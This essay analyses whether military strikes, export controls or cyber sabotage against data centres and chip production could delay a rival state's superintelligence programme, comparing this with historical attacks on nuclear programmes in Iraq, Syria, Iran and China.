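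The United States would not want to destroy TSMC, because it mainly supplies American companies. It could instead attack only China's own factories and tighten its export controls, which could replace part of the attack. China is in a much worse position. It would have to hit more targets with forces less able to fight far from home, and destroying TSMC would also cut off the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle. The model's author considers a preemptive Chinese attack almost infeasible.

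### Combined and repeated attacks

A medium attack hits both data centres and chip production. The longest delay it can cause is not much greater than that from attacking production alone. But it remains effective later in the race, because a defender that has lost its installed chips needs factories to replace them.

If an attack destroyed 90% of a country's chips and 90% of its future supply, the country would have a tenth of the compute it had planned for as long as the factories stayed closed. With growth of 2.25 times a year, its compute would be 2.8 years behind schedule. The delay to its AI could be shorter if algorithms kept improving, or longer if research slowed down.

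In a maximal attack, the attacker also destroys 90% of the compute the defender adds each month. If damage to the factories had already cut chip production by 90%, only 1% of the planned additions would remain. Each further loss of compute harms research more than the last, since a developer usually gives up its least useful experiments first.

Even these attacks delayed the rival by at most three years if they came in the last year before superintelligence. Under the model's assumptions, automated research is by then improving algorithms so quickly that the rival can make up for many of its missing chips.

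That limit may be too low. The AI Futures Project estimates that research with a tenth of the compute would be six times slower. At that rate, a rival that was a year from superintelligence and stayed at a tenth of its planned compute would need six years, a delay of five. The project's 80% interval gives delays of 2.5 to 7 years. The strike model also assumes that better algorithms help equally at any scale. If many of them work only with large amounts of compute, a damaged programme would benefit less from them and the delay would be longer.

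### Giving the surviving chips to one project

A government could offset much of the damage by taking chips from other users. In the model, the government gives the leading developer 90% of the surviving compute and 90% of whatever the country adds later, all for AI research. Doing this in the same month as a medium attack nearly cancelled the delay.

The model assumes that, before the attack, the leading developer uses 20% of its country's compute and spends 37% of that share on serving customers, which leaves 12.6% of national compute for its research. After an attack that destroys 90% of the country's chips, the government can give the developer 9% of the original national compute, so its research keeps about 71% of the compute it had before. If the attack destroys only half of the chips, the developer ends up with 3.6 times as much compute for research as before. The model's author therefore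 calls weak attacks "involuntary industrial policy" and thinks a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could have this effect on the United States.

A leading developer's 20% share is realistic for now. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the rest of the industry. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if the two companies had 20% of world compute and grew a third faster than everyone else, they would have about 80% within five years. A government would then have few other users to take chips from. If one developer had 80% of its country's compute, the same attack and emergency measures would leave it with only 18% of its research compute.

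China may concentrate its chips even before an attack. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, expects China to build clusters of more than 100,000 chips so that at least one Chinese developer can nearly match American developers. That would help China in the race but give an attacker fewer and more valuable targets.

The emergency measures would probably also work less smoothly than in the model. The surviving chips would be of different makes and in different buildings, and many would be running services people needed. Training would be harder if the chips stayed where they were, though distributed training methods could help, and moving them to one site would create a new target. A month is very little time for a government to arrange all this during a war, unless it had prepared.

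### Amazon's losses in the Gulf

Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 provide some evidence about recovery times. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that on 15 September, about six months later, Amazon's cloud company said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its three zones in the United Arab Emirates. A zone is one or more data centres that should keep working if another zone fails. Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline. *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the damage there affected several zones, more than Amazon had designed its backup arrangements to withstand.

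Reports differ on whether the buildings will reopen. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports that Amazon cannot restart several of the sites. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), published a day earlier, says Amazon was repairing them and had given no completion date. Either way, a few cheap drones disabled some sites for more than six months, long enough for the world's compute to increase by half at Dean's growth rate.

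Amazon as a whole lost very little. Haranas reports that the company committed $220 billion to expanding its infrastructure in 2026, while the facilities damaged in the first attacks were worth hundreds of millions. Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). This fits the strike model, in which individual sites may never recover but new capacity elsewhere soon makes up for the loss. A national AI programme that lost most of its sites at once would have fewer places to move its work.

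Customers had kept no other copies of the unrecoverable data. An AI developer could avoid that kind of loss by storing copies of its models at distant sites. It might then lose years of investment in chips but keep the models it had already trained.

The attacks also bear on the assumption that investment continues. The strike model's author expects private investors and insurers to be reluctant to pay for new data centres after an attack, but thinks the government might pay instead. By September OpenAI had still not signed a lease at a planned five-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi, where it was to be the first tenant. The attacks may be one reason, but OpenAI could build elsewhere, while a government trying to save its national programme would have fewer alternatives. The Emirates have not given up and are considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients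 to abandon Middle East data centers*.

### Targets other than compute

The strike model includes only damage to chips and chip production. An attacker could also try to interrupt electricity, damage the companies that supply chip factories, or disrupt researchers' work. Some of these attacks could lengthen the delay, but they would harm more civilians and look more like general war, which would make severe retaliation more likely.

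The war with Iran has already affected the AI supply chain indirectly. Epoch AI reports that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz raised electricity costs in much of Asia and Europe but not in the United States, which produces more natural gas than it uses. Most AI chips come from East Asia, so a conflict can make them more expensive even if no one attacks a chip factory.

A rival could also slow construction without damaging anything. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns that foreign information campaigns could stir up local opposition to data centres and to the power and water projects they need. In the strike model, new compute matters more than existing compute, so delaying many projects by several months might matter more than destroying a few finished sites. This method would probably work better against the United States than against China, where local opponents have less power to stop a project.

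### Cyber sabotage

Hacking may carry less risk of war than bombing, but its effects are harder to predict. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports major gaps in the cyber and physical security of American AI sites, and says that security at leading developers falls far short of what they would need against foreign governments. It also warns that components from China could contain hidden means of sabotage, and that reducing this danger involves hard trade-offs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that the United States lacks a clear strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of its AI, and recommends committing to specific responses, such as sanctions.

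These assessments are more useful for defending American sites than for sabotaging Chinese ones. Chinese data centres may have similar weaknesses, but the American government would have to find out for itself. It would also have to assume that China could sabotage American projects in the same ways.

A cyberattack often works only once. When a system fails, its operators look for the cause, and if they find a software flaw, the software's maker can send a fix to every customer, including sites the attacker has not yet hit. The strike model's author expects that after several serious incidents, large cloud companies would disconnect their most sensitive clusters from the internet, limit what each employee knows and screen staff more carefully.

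Suppose an attacker knows of six unrepaired flaws and can use each to stop a project for a month. Using them one after another would delay the project by six months at most. The delay would be shorter if the defender found some of the other flaws while investigating the first attack, or had already moved its work to a second site. Using all six at once might cause more confusion, but would leave none for later. Sabotage that damages equipment could cause a longer delay, because the defender would need spare parts as well as repaired software.

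The attacker could do better if it found new flaws faster than the defender repaired old ones. A lead in AI could help directly here, since the state with the best hacking model might keep finding flaws that nobody else knew about. In Project Glasswing, companies repaired their own code much faster than volunteers repaired open-source software, which suggests that this advantage would be greatest against neglected software. But a government protecting its most important AI project would probably make repairs at a pace more like the companies' than the volunteers'. The advantage would also end when the rival had a comparable model.

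*Against racing to AGI* considers it implausible that sabotage and the threat of it would permanently halt AI progress, but they might delay the most advanced systems. The delay might affect the enforcing state as well as its rival.

### Delaying a project and denying it

The enforcing state might need only a delay. If it were six months ahead and set its rival back by two years without losing time itself, its lead would grow to two and a half years, more than Aschenbrenner hoped for. It could use that time to make its own AI safer or to negotiate. A small lead would then be enough, provided the state could carry out the attack and protect its own project from retaliation.

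The strike model's author doubts that the delay would be very useful. A government that had just lost its data centres would probably move its remaining AI work to hardened sites under military control and concentrate on capabilities that could help it against the attacker. It would have less reason to spend time on safety, and might try to evade any inspections it accepted. An attack could also persuade leaders who had not taken superintelligence seriously that it was worth almost any sacrifice.

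The enforcing state would have to keep repeating the attack to stop the rival from building superintelligence. If each campaign gained three years, delaying the project by ten years would take four campaigns, and the model's author expects each one to involve at least several dozen targets. By the later campaigns, the rival would have dispersed its chips and improved its air defences. If the attacker found and destroyed only half of the new compute each month, instead of the 90% that the maximal scenario assumes, five times as much would survive.

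Better algorithms would also increase the number of sites that mattered. If algorithms doubled in efficiency each year, after five years about 3,000 chips could do work that once needed 100,000. The enforcing state would have to find and destroy much smaller sites, which the rival would be trying harder to hide.

Export controls could reduce the number of new chips, and cyberattacks could replace some of the bombing. But the United States would probably need lasting control of much of China's airspace to keep destroying well-defended sites across the country for years. For that, it would need an overwhelming advantage in conventional war, though it would not have to destroy China's nuclear forces. A lead of a few months in AI models would be unlikely to provide that advantage.

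## What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest historical precedent for stopping a technology by force. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counted more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons, a count that predates the recent wars with Iran. Israel destroyed one reactor in Iraq and another in Syria with very little harm to itself. In 2025 the United States and Israel did far more damage in Iran, but according to American intelligence they delayed an Iranian bomb by only about six months.

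### Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running. Israel had the better air force, and Iraq was busy fighting Iran, whose aircraft had done only minor damage to the reactor the previous September. Israel could learn a lot about the reactor in advance because France had supplied it openly and it was under international safeguards. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and every Israeli aircraft returned. The UN Security Council condemned Israel, but Iraq did not retaliate at the time.

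Israel knew much less about what Iraq would do with the reactor. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said Saddam Hussein would have produced three, four or five bombs. But the Iraqi programme was drifting and the reactor was not well designed for weapons work, according to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. Iraq would have had to deceive the inspectors to make plutonium there, and would probably have lost its fuel supply if caught.

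Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. It also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium. The new programme was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the main nuclear site.

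Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, quotes the opposing view, that the raid ended Saddam's nuclear ambitions for good, along with work by the political scientist Dan Reiter that disputes it. Iraq was still working on a bomb when it lost the Gulf War in 1991, and the war and the inspections afterwards stopped the work. Supporters of the raid can point out that Iraq still had no bomb by then, and Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the raid closed off the faster method. Nobody can know whether Saddam would have started a weapons programme without the raid, perhaps because of his war with Iran. If he would have, the raid gained Israel several years, but otherwise it created the danger it was meant to prevent.

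The secret programme was also much harder to attack than the reactor. Aschenbrenner treats the Gulf War as a model of a decisive lead, yet American planners began the air campaign with only two nuclear sites on their target list. UN inspectors later found more than 20. Fuhrmann reports that many bombs aimed at nuclear sites missed, and that some sites survived because the United States did not know about them. The coalition had the military superiority to defeat Iraq's army in weeks, but it still didn't know where much of the weapons programme was.

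Israel's second raid, in September 2007, was more successful. Syria was building a reactor at al Kibar with help from North Korea. Israel had reportedly obtained photographs from inside the building, and again had a much better air force than its target. Israel first asked President George W. Bush to destroy the reactor, and he wrote in his memoirs that American aircraft could have done so easily. The raid heavily damaged the reactor before it began operating. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and did not retaliate. According to Fuhrmann, few leaders condemned Israel.

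No evidence has emerged that Syria tried to rebuild. Israel did not admit to the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria to do nothing, because President Assad could avoid public humiliation by pretending nothing important had happened. Civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, so it is hard to say how long the delay would have lasted otherwise.

Each country's project depended entirely on one building that foreigners had helped construct. Israel could destroy that building without being able to conquer the country, which supports the claim that enforcement can take a much smaller lead than dominance. But Israel probably already had nuclear weapons, and neither country did.

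### Stuxnet

The worm Stuxnet is the best-known attempt to set back a nuclear programme without bombs. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, until some of them broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The plant was not connected to the internet, so the worm probably arrived on a portable drive. The attackers knew in detail which equipment Iran used and how it was arranged, and they reportedly tested the worm on centrifuges of the same type.

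Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. It had spare machines, and its output of enriched uranium kept growing. Obama administration officials estimated that sabotage had delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years, but outside experts were more sceptical. A security company in Belarus discovered the Stuxnet worm in June 2010, and other researchers soon published details of how it worked, which helped Iran remove it.

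In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that hacking of this kind slightly increases the power that strong states already have over weak ones, because building the worm took intelligence, engineering and testing that few governments could manage. Many people had taken the operation as proof of nearly the opposite, that hacking would let weak states hurt strong ones. The attackers also had to limit the damage. If they had broken too many centrifuges at once, the Iranians would have looked harder for the cause.

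Lindsay wrote long before AI models could find thousands of software flaws in a month. A state with the best such model might now need fewer experts, but it would still have to learn what equipment its rival used and get the worm into the building. It would also still need restraint, which is a bigger drawback against AI than against centrifuges. Slowly breaking machines for a year may be worthwhile against a programme that takes decades, but not against a training run that lasts a few months.

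Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with military force. American officials blamed Iran for later cyberattacks on American banks and for a 2012 cyberattack that wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's national oil company. If these were retaliation, they were much milder than a missile attack, which is consistent with the hope that covert sabotage carries less risk.

### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

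Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, air defences and military leaders from 13 to 24 June 2025. It soon controlled much of Iran's airspace, but it had no bomb that could reach the enrichment plant at Fordow, deep under a mountain. On 22 June, American B-2 bombers dropped 14 bombs of about 13.6 tonnes each on Fordow and Natanz, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. The attackers knew where the enrichment plants were and roughly how many centrifuges they held, partly because IAEA inspectors had been reporting on them for years.

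The attacks knocked out all of the nearly 22,000 centrifuges installed at Iran's three known enrichment sites, according to an analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). They also badly damaged Iran's ability to make new ones. By the AI strike model's measure, this was better than the maximal attack, which destroys 90% of the target's compute.

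Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities, killing about 30 people. It also fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, after giving warning. A ceasefire began within two days of the American attack.

Estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme conflicted from the start. NPR's *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) describes a leaked American assessment that estimated a delay of a few months. The White House called the report of this assessment "flat-out wrong" and said a key site had been destroyed. In July the Pentagon estimated one to two years. American intelligence agencies later estimated a shorter delay. Before the strikes they thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards in about nine to 12 months, according to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon, says report* (2026).

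These estimates partly measure different things. Iran would probably need years to replace 22,000 centrifuges and the factories that made them. It would need far fewer centrifuges to build one bomb, because it had already done most of the enrichment.

### The missing uranium

In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began. If Iran enriched this stock to weapons grade, which is about 90%, it would have enough for ten bombs.

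Enriching uranium from 60% to weapons-grade 90% takes little additional work. Engineers measure this work in separative work units. Producing 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, takes about 4,800 units from natural uranium, but only about 60 from uranium already enriched to 60%. An advanced Iranian centrifuge does around five units a year, so 100 of them could produce enough for one bomb in about six weeks once they were running. The strikes would have had to destroy more than 99.5% of Iran's 22,000 centrifuges to leave fewer than 100, and Iran may also have had more in storage.

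Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the IAEA and Western governments believe most of Iran's 60% enriched uranium is intact. Much of it was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The strikes hit the entrance, but diplomats said the complex itself seemed largely unharmed, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The agency could not tell what they were doing there.

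The agency has also never seen an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day but cancelled when Israel began bombing that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency's admission in November 2026 that it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. If Israel had attacked a week later, it would probably have known much more about this target.

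Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in September, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium. Even so, Iran continued to admit inspectors to undamaged facilities, and by late February 2026 they had visited 12 of the 13 at least once. The exception was a power plant in the early stages of construction. Iran had not let them into any of the damaged facilities.

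The strikes destroyed most of Iran's machinery, but they also left outsiders knowing much less about its programme. Inspectors are supposed to check highly enriched uranium every month, and until June 2025 they could regularly confirm that Iran had not moved its stock to a secret plant. An enforcing state that bombed declared data centres might similarly lose track of the chips and models that survived.

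### What the 2026 war added

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after the latest round of US-Iranian talks. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit air defences, missile sites and airfields. Sullivan (2026) recounts in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* that President Trump's stated aims included ensuring Iran could never have a nuclear weapon.

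Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May that, after two months of war, American intelligence agencies had not changed their estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. Most of the new attacks were on conventional military targets, although Israel also hit several important nuclear sites. There may have been little left to gain from bombing the enrichment plants, which were already in ruins, and the uranium was underground or in places the attackers did not know about. The IAEA also made no major changes to its assessment in its first report after the war began, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026).

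Inspectors, however, lost most of the access they still had. They left when the war began and have since inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, in June and September. In November Iran told the agency that it would not even discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening further attacks, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. The size of the reward suggests that the United States still lacked the information it most wanted, despite controlling the air.

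*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the agency's board meeting on 19 November. They said the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge about Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. Even if Iran let inspectors back in and showed them 440 kg of uranium, the inspectors would have to work out whether Iran had enriched or replaced any of it in the meantime.

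Iran has not given in on the uranium. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) summarises a July assessment that the strikes were unlikely to make Iran's government more flexible. International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) reports that in November Iranian officials were still rejecting proposals to send the uranium abroad, while Trump said he did not need a nuclear deal.

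The war also hurt the stronger side. Ben Ari (2026) reports in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* that by late August it was draining American weapons stocks and political support. Even without nuclear weapons and after losing many of its leaders, Iran had damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf and was still disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

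None of this proves that the attacks failed. Iranian officials said in 2025 that the damage had stopped enrichment, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and there is no public evidence that Iran has begun building a bomb. The estimated nine to 12 months have passed since June 2025, but the estimate was of how long Iran would take to build a bomb once it decided to. Iran may have decided not to, perhaps because it expects the United States and Israel to notice and attack again. If so, the threat of more strikes may have delayed a bomb for longer than the damage did. Its leaders might equally have concluded that only a bomb would protect them. Inspectors could help to establish which is true, but they are no longer in Iran.

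Future attacks would probably face harder targets. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, reports that Israel and the United States did not attack Pickaxe Mountain, an underground complex near Natanz, in June 2025. By September 2026 a new report had raised alarm about the site, and Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike it, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

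### When states attack, and with what result

Fuhrmann and Kreps' *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear sites or seriously considered it, so its findings do not rest on a few famous cases. It finds that states attack when they feel highly threatened, especially if they have fought the other country before or if it is a dictatorship. The risk of military retaliation or international condemnation does not seem to deter them. Another team later got the same main result from the study's data and code, so the calculation is sound, but they did not test whether the result holds under other assumptions.

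The finding makes it more believable that frightened governments will take large risks to stop a rival's superintelligence, as MAIM assumes. But nearly all the attacks that states actually carried out were on countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the data provide little evidence of how the fear of nuclear war would affect a government's decision.

Of the 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, those in peacetime delayed the target's programme, but not by much. Wartime attacks were less effective, because attackers often missed or did not know where the most important sites were. In November 1943, for example, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water for its nuclear research, but set production back by only a few months. Allied saboteurs did better the next year, when they sank the ferry carrying the remaining heavy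 water to Germany.

The most successful attacks came long before the target could have built a bomb, when its programme still depended on one or two sites. That is also when the attacker has the weakest case for using force, since the danger is distant and may never arise. Attacks on chip factories pose the same dilemma.

The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that an attack can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Iraq in the 1980s fits this warning well but Syria does not, perhaps because Iraq still had the money, the scientists and a leader determined to have a bomb.

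### Chips, uranium and software

An AI programme differs from a nuclear one in what an attack can destroy and what the target can recover.

| | Replacing it | Hiding it | Copying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | Takes centrifuges and months or years of work | Easy, since enough for a bomb fits in a car | Impossible |
| AI chips | Takes months if the factories are running, years if they are not | Hard in large numbers, because of power and cooling | Possible only in a few advanced factories |
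| Models and algorithms | Takes hours or days from a backup | Very easy | Almost free |

The nuclear record may overstate how long an attack would delay an AI programme. Iran had spent almost 20 years installing the centrifuges it lost in 12 days. A country whose compute more than doubles every year could replace an equal share of its chips much sooner, unless the attacker also cut off its supply of new ones.

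For an attacker, the most encouraging part of the comparison with Iraq and Syria is supply. Neither country could build another reactor without foreign help, and neither got it. China still gets many of its best chips from abroad, so export controls could make an attack on its data centres more effective. But China also has its own chip factories, and in that respect it is more like Iran, which made its own centrifuges.

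A trained model is a close equivalent of the missing uranium. The uranium holds the results of years of enrichment and the model holds those of an expensive training run, and either could survive an attack on the machines that produced it. The model is harder to control, because an enforcing state could never be sure it had found every copy, whereas it might one day seize or destroy all 440 kg of Iran's uranium and know that it had got all of it. However, a model can't do anything without chips to run it.

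Attackers can also kill scientists, who take years to replace. In June 2025, Israel killed more than a dozen who had worked on Iran's programme. But if AI systems were doing most of the research, a developer could restore them from a backup as soon as it had enough chips.

A six-month delay is short for a country that has been working on enrichment for decades, but Kokotajlo estimates that the whole American lead in AI is about that long. An attack that caused no more delay than the one on Iran could therefore double that lead, if the attacker lost no time itself.

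### How superior the attackers were

The attackers' lead in nuclear technology did little to make these attacks possible. The United States built its first bomb 80 years before it struck Fordow, but the strike depended on stealth bombers, very heavy bombs and control of the air. US nuclear weapons may have discouraged Iran from escalating, but they could not help find the uranium. AI might be different, because a better model could directly improve a state's hacking and intelligence analysis. Still, these attacks worked mostly because of conventional military superiority, which a lead of a few months in AI would not provide.

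Attackers needed greater military superiority when the target had stronger defences and more sites. Israel could destroy a single reactor above ground with a few aircraft, but it needed help from the United States, which has the world's strongest air force, to reach Iran's underground plant at Fordow. The two countries could bomb almost anything they could find in Iran, but after two campaigns they still could not account for its enriched uranium.

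China would be a much harder and more dangerous target than the countries in these cases. It has many more sites than Iran, modern air defences and an industry that can replace much of what it loses. Syria did not retaliate after losing its reactor, but China has nuclear weapons, so an American president could not count on it to show the same restraint after losing its data centres.

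## Whether a nuclear-armed rival would give way or retaliate

Israel and the United States have attacked the nuclear programmes of countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Three times between 1945 and 1969, some people wanted a superpower to use its large military advantage to stop a major rival's nuclear programme by force. The superpower held back each time, even though in two of the cases the rival did not yet have any nuclear weapons.

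### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. *Historical Trends on Preemption* lists Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those whose reasoning supported a preventive war against Stalin while the monopoly lasted. The idea was never seriously considered. According to the paper, the main reason was probably Americans' moral aversion to starting wars. Another was the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler, which made waiting seem less dangerous.

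The idea of preventive war influenced military planning. Gentile, writing about postwar American strategy, reports that leaders often advocated it cryptically because Americans liked to think they never struck first.

The monopoly also gave the United States only limited power. In mid-1948 it had only about 50 atomic bombs and few aircraft that could deliver them, while the Soviet army could have responded by invading Western Europe. American intelligence knew little about the Soviet programme. Weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought the most likely date for a bomb was mid-1953. Stopping the programme would probably have taken a full-scale war, not just a few raids, and the United States could not have been sure of winning it with acceptable losses. The case is therefore weak evidence about how a truly dominant state would behave.

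### The United States and China, 1963 and 1964

The United States had a much greater advantage over China in 1963, when it had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and China had none. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), a study of declassified American documents, quotes an adviser who recalled that President Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Kennedy wondered aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear facilities, since there were only a couple of them.

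The idea looked harder as officials studied it more closely. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed measures from propaganda and blockades to a nuclear strike on one target, but their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, called overt force unrealistic. He saw a strong chance of retaliation and escalation if the United States acted alone. Soviet approval would make a great difference, so in July Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Khrushchev was not interested and predicted that nuclear weapons would make China "more restrained".

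In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing, but it required so many flights that they suggested looking into a nuclear attack instead.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, completed the most thorough assessment in April 1964. He warned that the United States might not know all the targets. Even a successful attack would delay China by only four or five years, after which it would probably have rebuilt underground, with better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia. Johnson thought an attack would have benefits, especially in giving India and Japan less reason to build their own bombs. But he expected a nuclear-armed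 China to be cautious, so he did not think the benefits justified the risk.

Johnson was right to worry about missing targets. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor they suspected at Baotou. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Johnson's own study had described as "incomplete and possibly incompleteable". The plant had produced its first satisfactory bomb material that January. If commandos had destroyed the suspected reactor, China might still have tested its bomb on time.

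The National Security Archive (2001), a research group that collects declassified documents, notes that the CIA detected preparations for the test. But in August 1964 the agency predicted the test would not happen before the end of the year, and China carried it out on 16 October.

On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's top advisers concluded that it would be better to let China test than to attack it alone and without provocation, and Johnson agreed. They kept open the option of hitting the nuclear sites if war broke out for another reason, and they approached the Soviet Union once more, again without success. Burr and Richelson think Johnson mainly wanted to avoid a war with China, and that the coming election probably made restraint more attractive.

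China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so fear of nuclear war with China does not explain the decision not to strike. The United States already had about as large a nuclear lead as a state could have, but that lead did not reveal where to strike, protect Taiwan or keep China from rebuilding. Better intelligence would have helped locate the targets. A government that believed a rival's AI would end its independence might accept the danger to an ally and the chance that the rival would rebuild, as Kennedy perhaps would have done if he had lived.

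### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

By 1969 China had nuclear weapons, but the CIA estimated that it had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, which a surprise attack might have destroyed. Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, puts Soviet strength along the border at 270,000 to 290,000 men, far better equipped than the larger Chinese army. The Soviet Union had also moved mobile nuclear missiles there.

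This superiority did not keep China from attacking first. On 2 March Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. According to Gerson, Mao Zedong wanted to discourage further Soviet pressure, but Soviet leaders saw the ambush as plain aggression and struck back two weeks later. They then offered border talks while hinting that they might use nuclear weapons.

The first hints came in radio broadcasts and newspapers. Moscow publicly denied them, and China ignored them. Between April and August, Soviet officials also asked American officials and foreign Communist parties how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) includes the American record of an August lunch at which a KGB officer working as a diplomat put the question to a State Department official. The State Department put the chance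 of an attack at less than even, but Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, took the question more seriously.

On 27 August the director of the CIA told reporters about the Soviet inquiries, and China at last took the threat seriously. It ordered people in large cities to dig shelters, and on 11 September Premier Zhou Enlai met his Soviet counterpart at Beijing airport. Gerson counts this as a rare case in which nuclear threats made a country do something it had refused to do.

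China had agreed to negotiate about its border, a much smaller concession than giving up a nuclear programme. It also became more dangerous. The Soviet threat had to frighten China to work, but it probably frightened China more than Moscow intended. Chinese leaders suspected the talks were cover for a surprise attack, and most had left Beijing by mid-October. On 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it is known to have done so.

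Gerson found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever seriously contemplated a nuclear strike, although it may have considered a conventional one more seriously. The Soviet threats may have been a bluff, but if they were not, China's army probably did more than its few missiles to deter an attack. Zhou warned that China would treat an attack on its nuclear bases as the start of a war and "fight to the bitter end", and Soviet officials dreaded an endless war against a country of 700 million people. A rival may therefore be able to deter an attack on its AI projects even if the attacker could destroy its nuclear forces.

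### Delaney's estimate for AI

China now has hundreds of warheads instead of a handful, and an AI project is a different kind of target from a uranium plant. In an essay for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Oscar Delaney estimates the probability of each of three steps in a hypothetical confrontation where the United States is developing superintelligence alone and China tries to stop it.

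For the first step, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. He thinks Chinese intelligence will follow American progress closely, but that officials may find talk of superintelligence too speculative. If China does expect this loss, he gives a 60% chance that its actions delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60% chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war.

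Out of 1,000 such confrontations, China would expect disaster in 700. It would act effectively in 60% of those, or 420. The United States would back down in 60% of those 420, or 252, which gives Delaney's overall figure of about 25%. Each later probability already assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the multiplication does not require the steps to be independent, though Delaney describes them as largely so.

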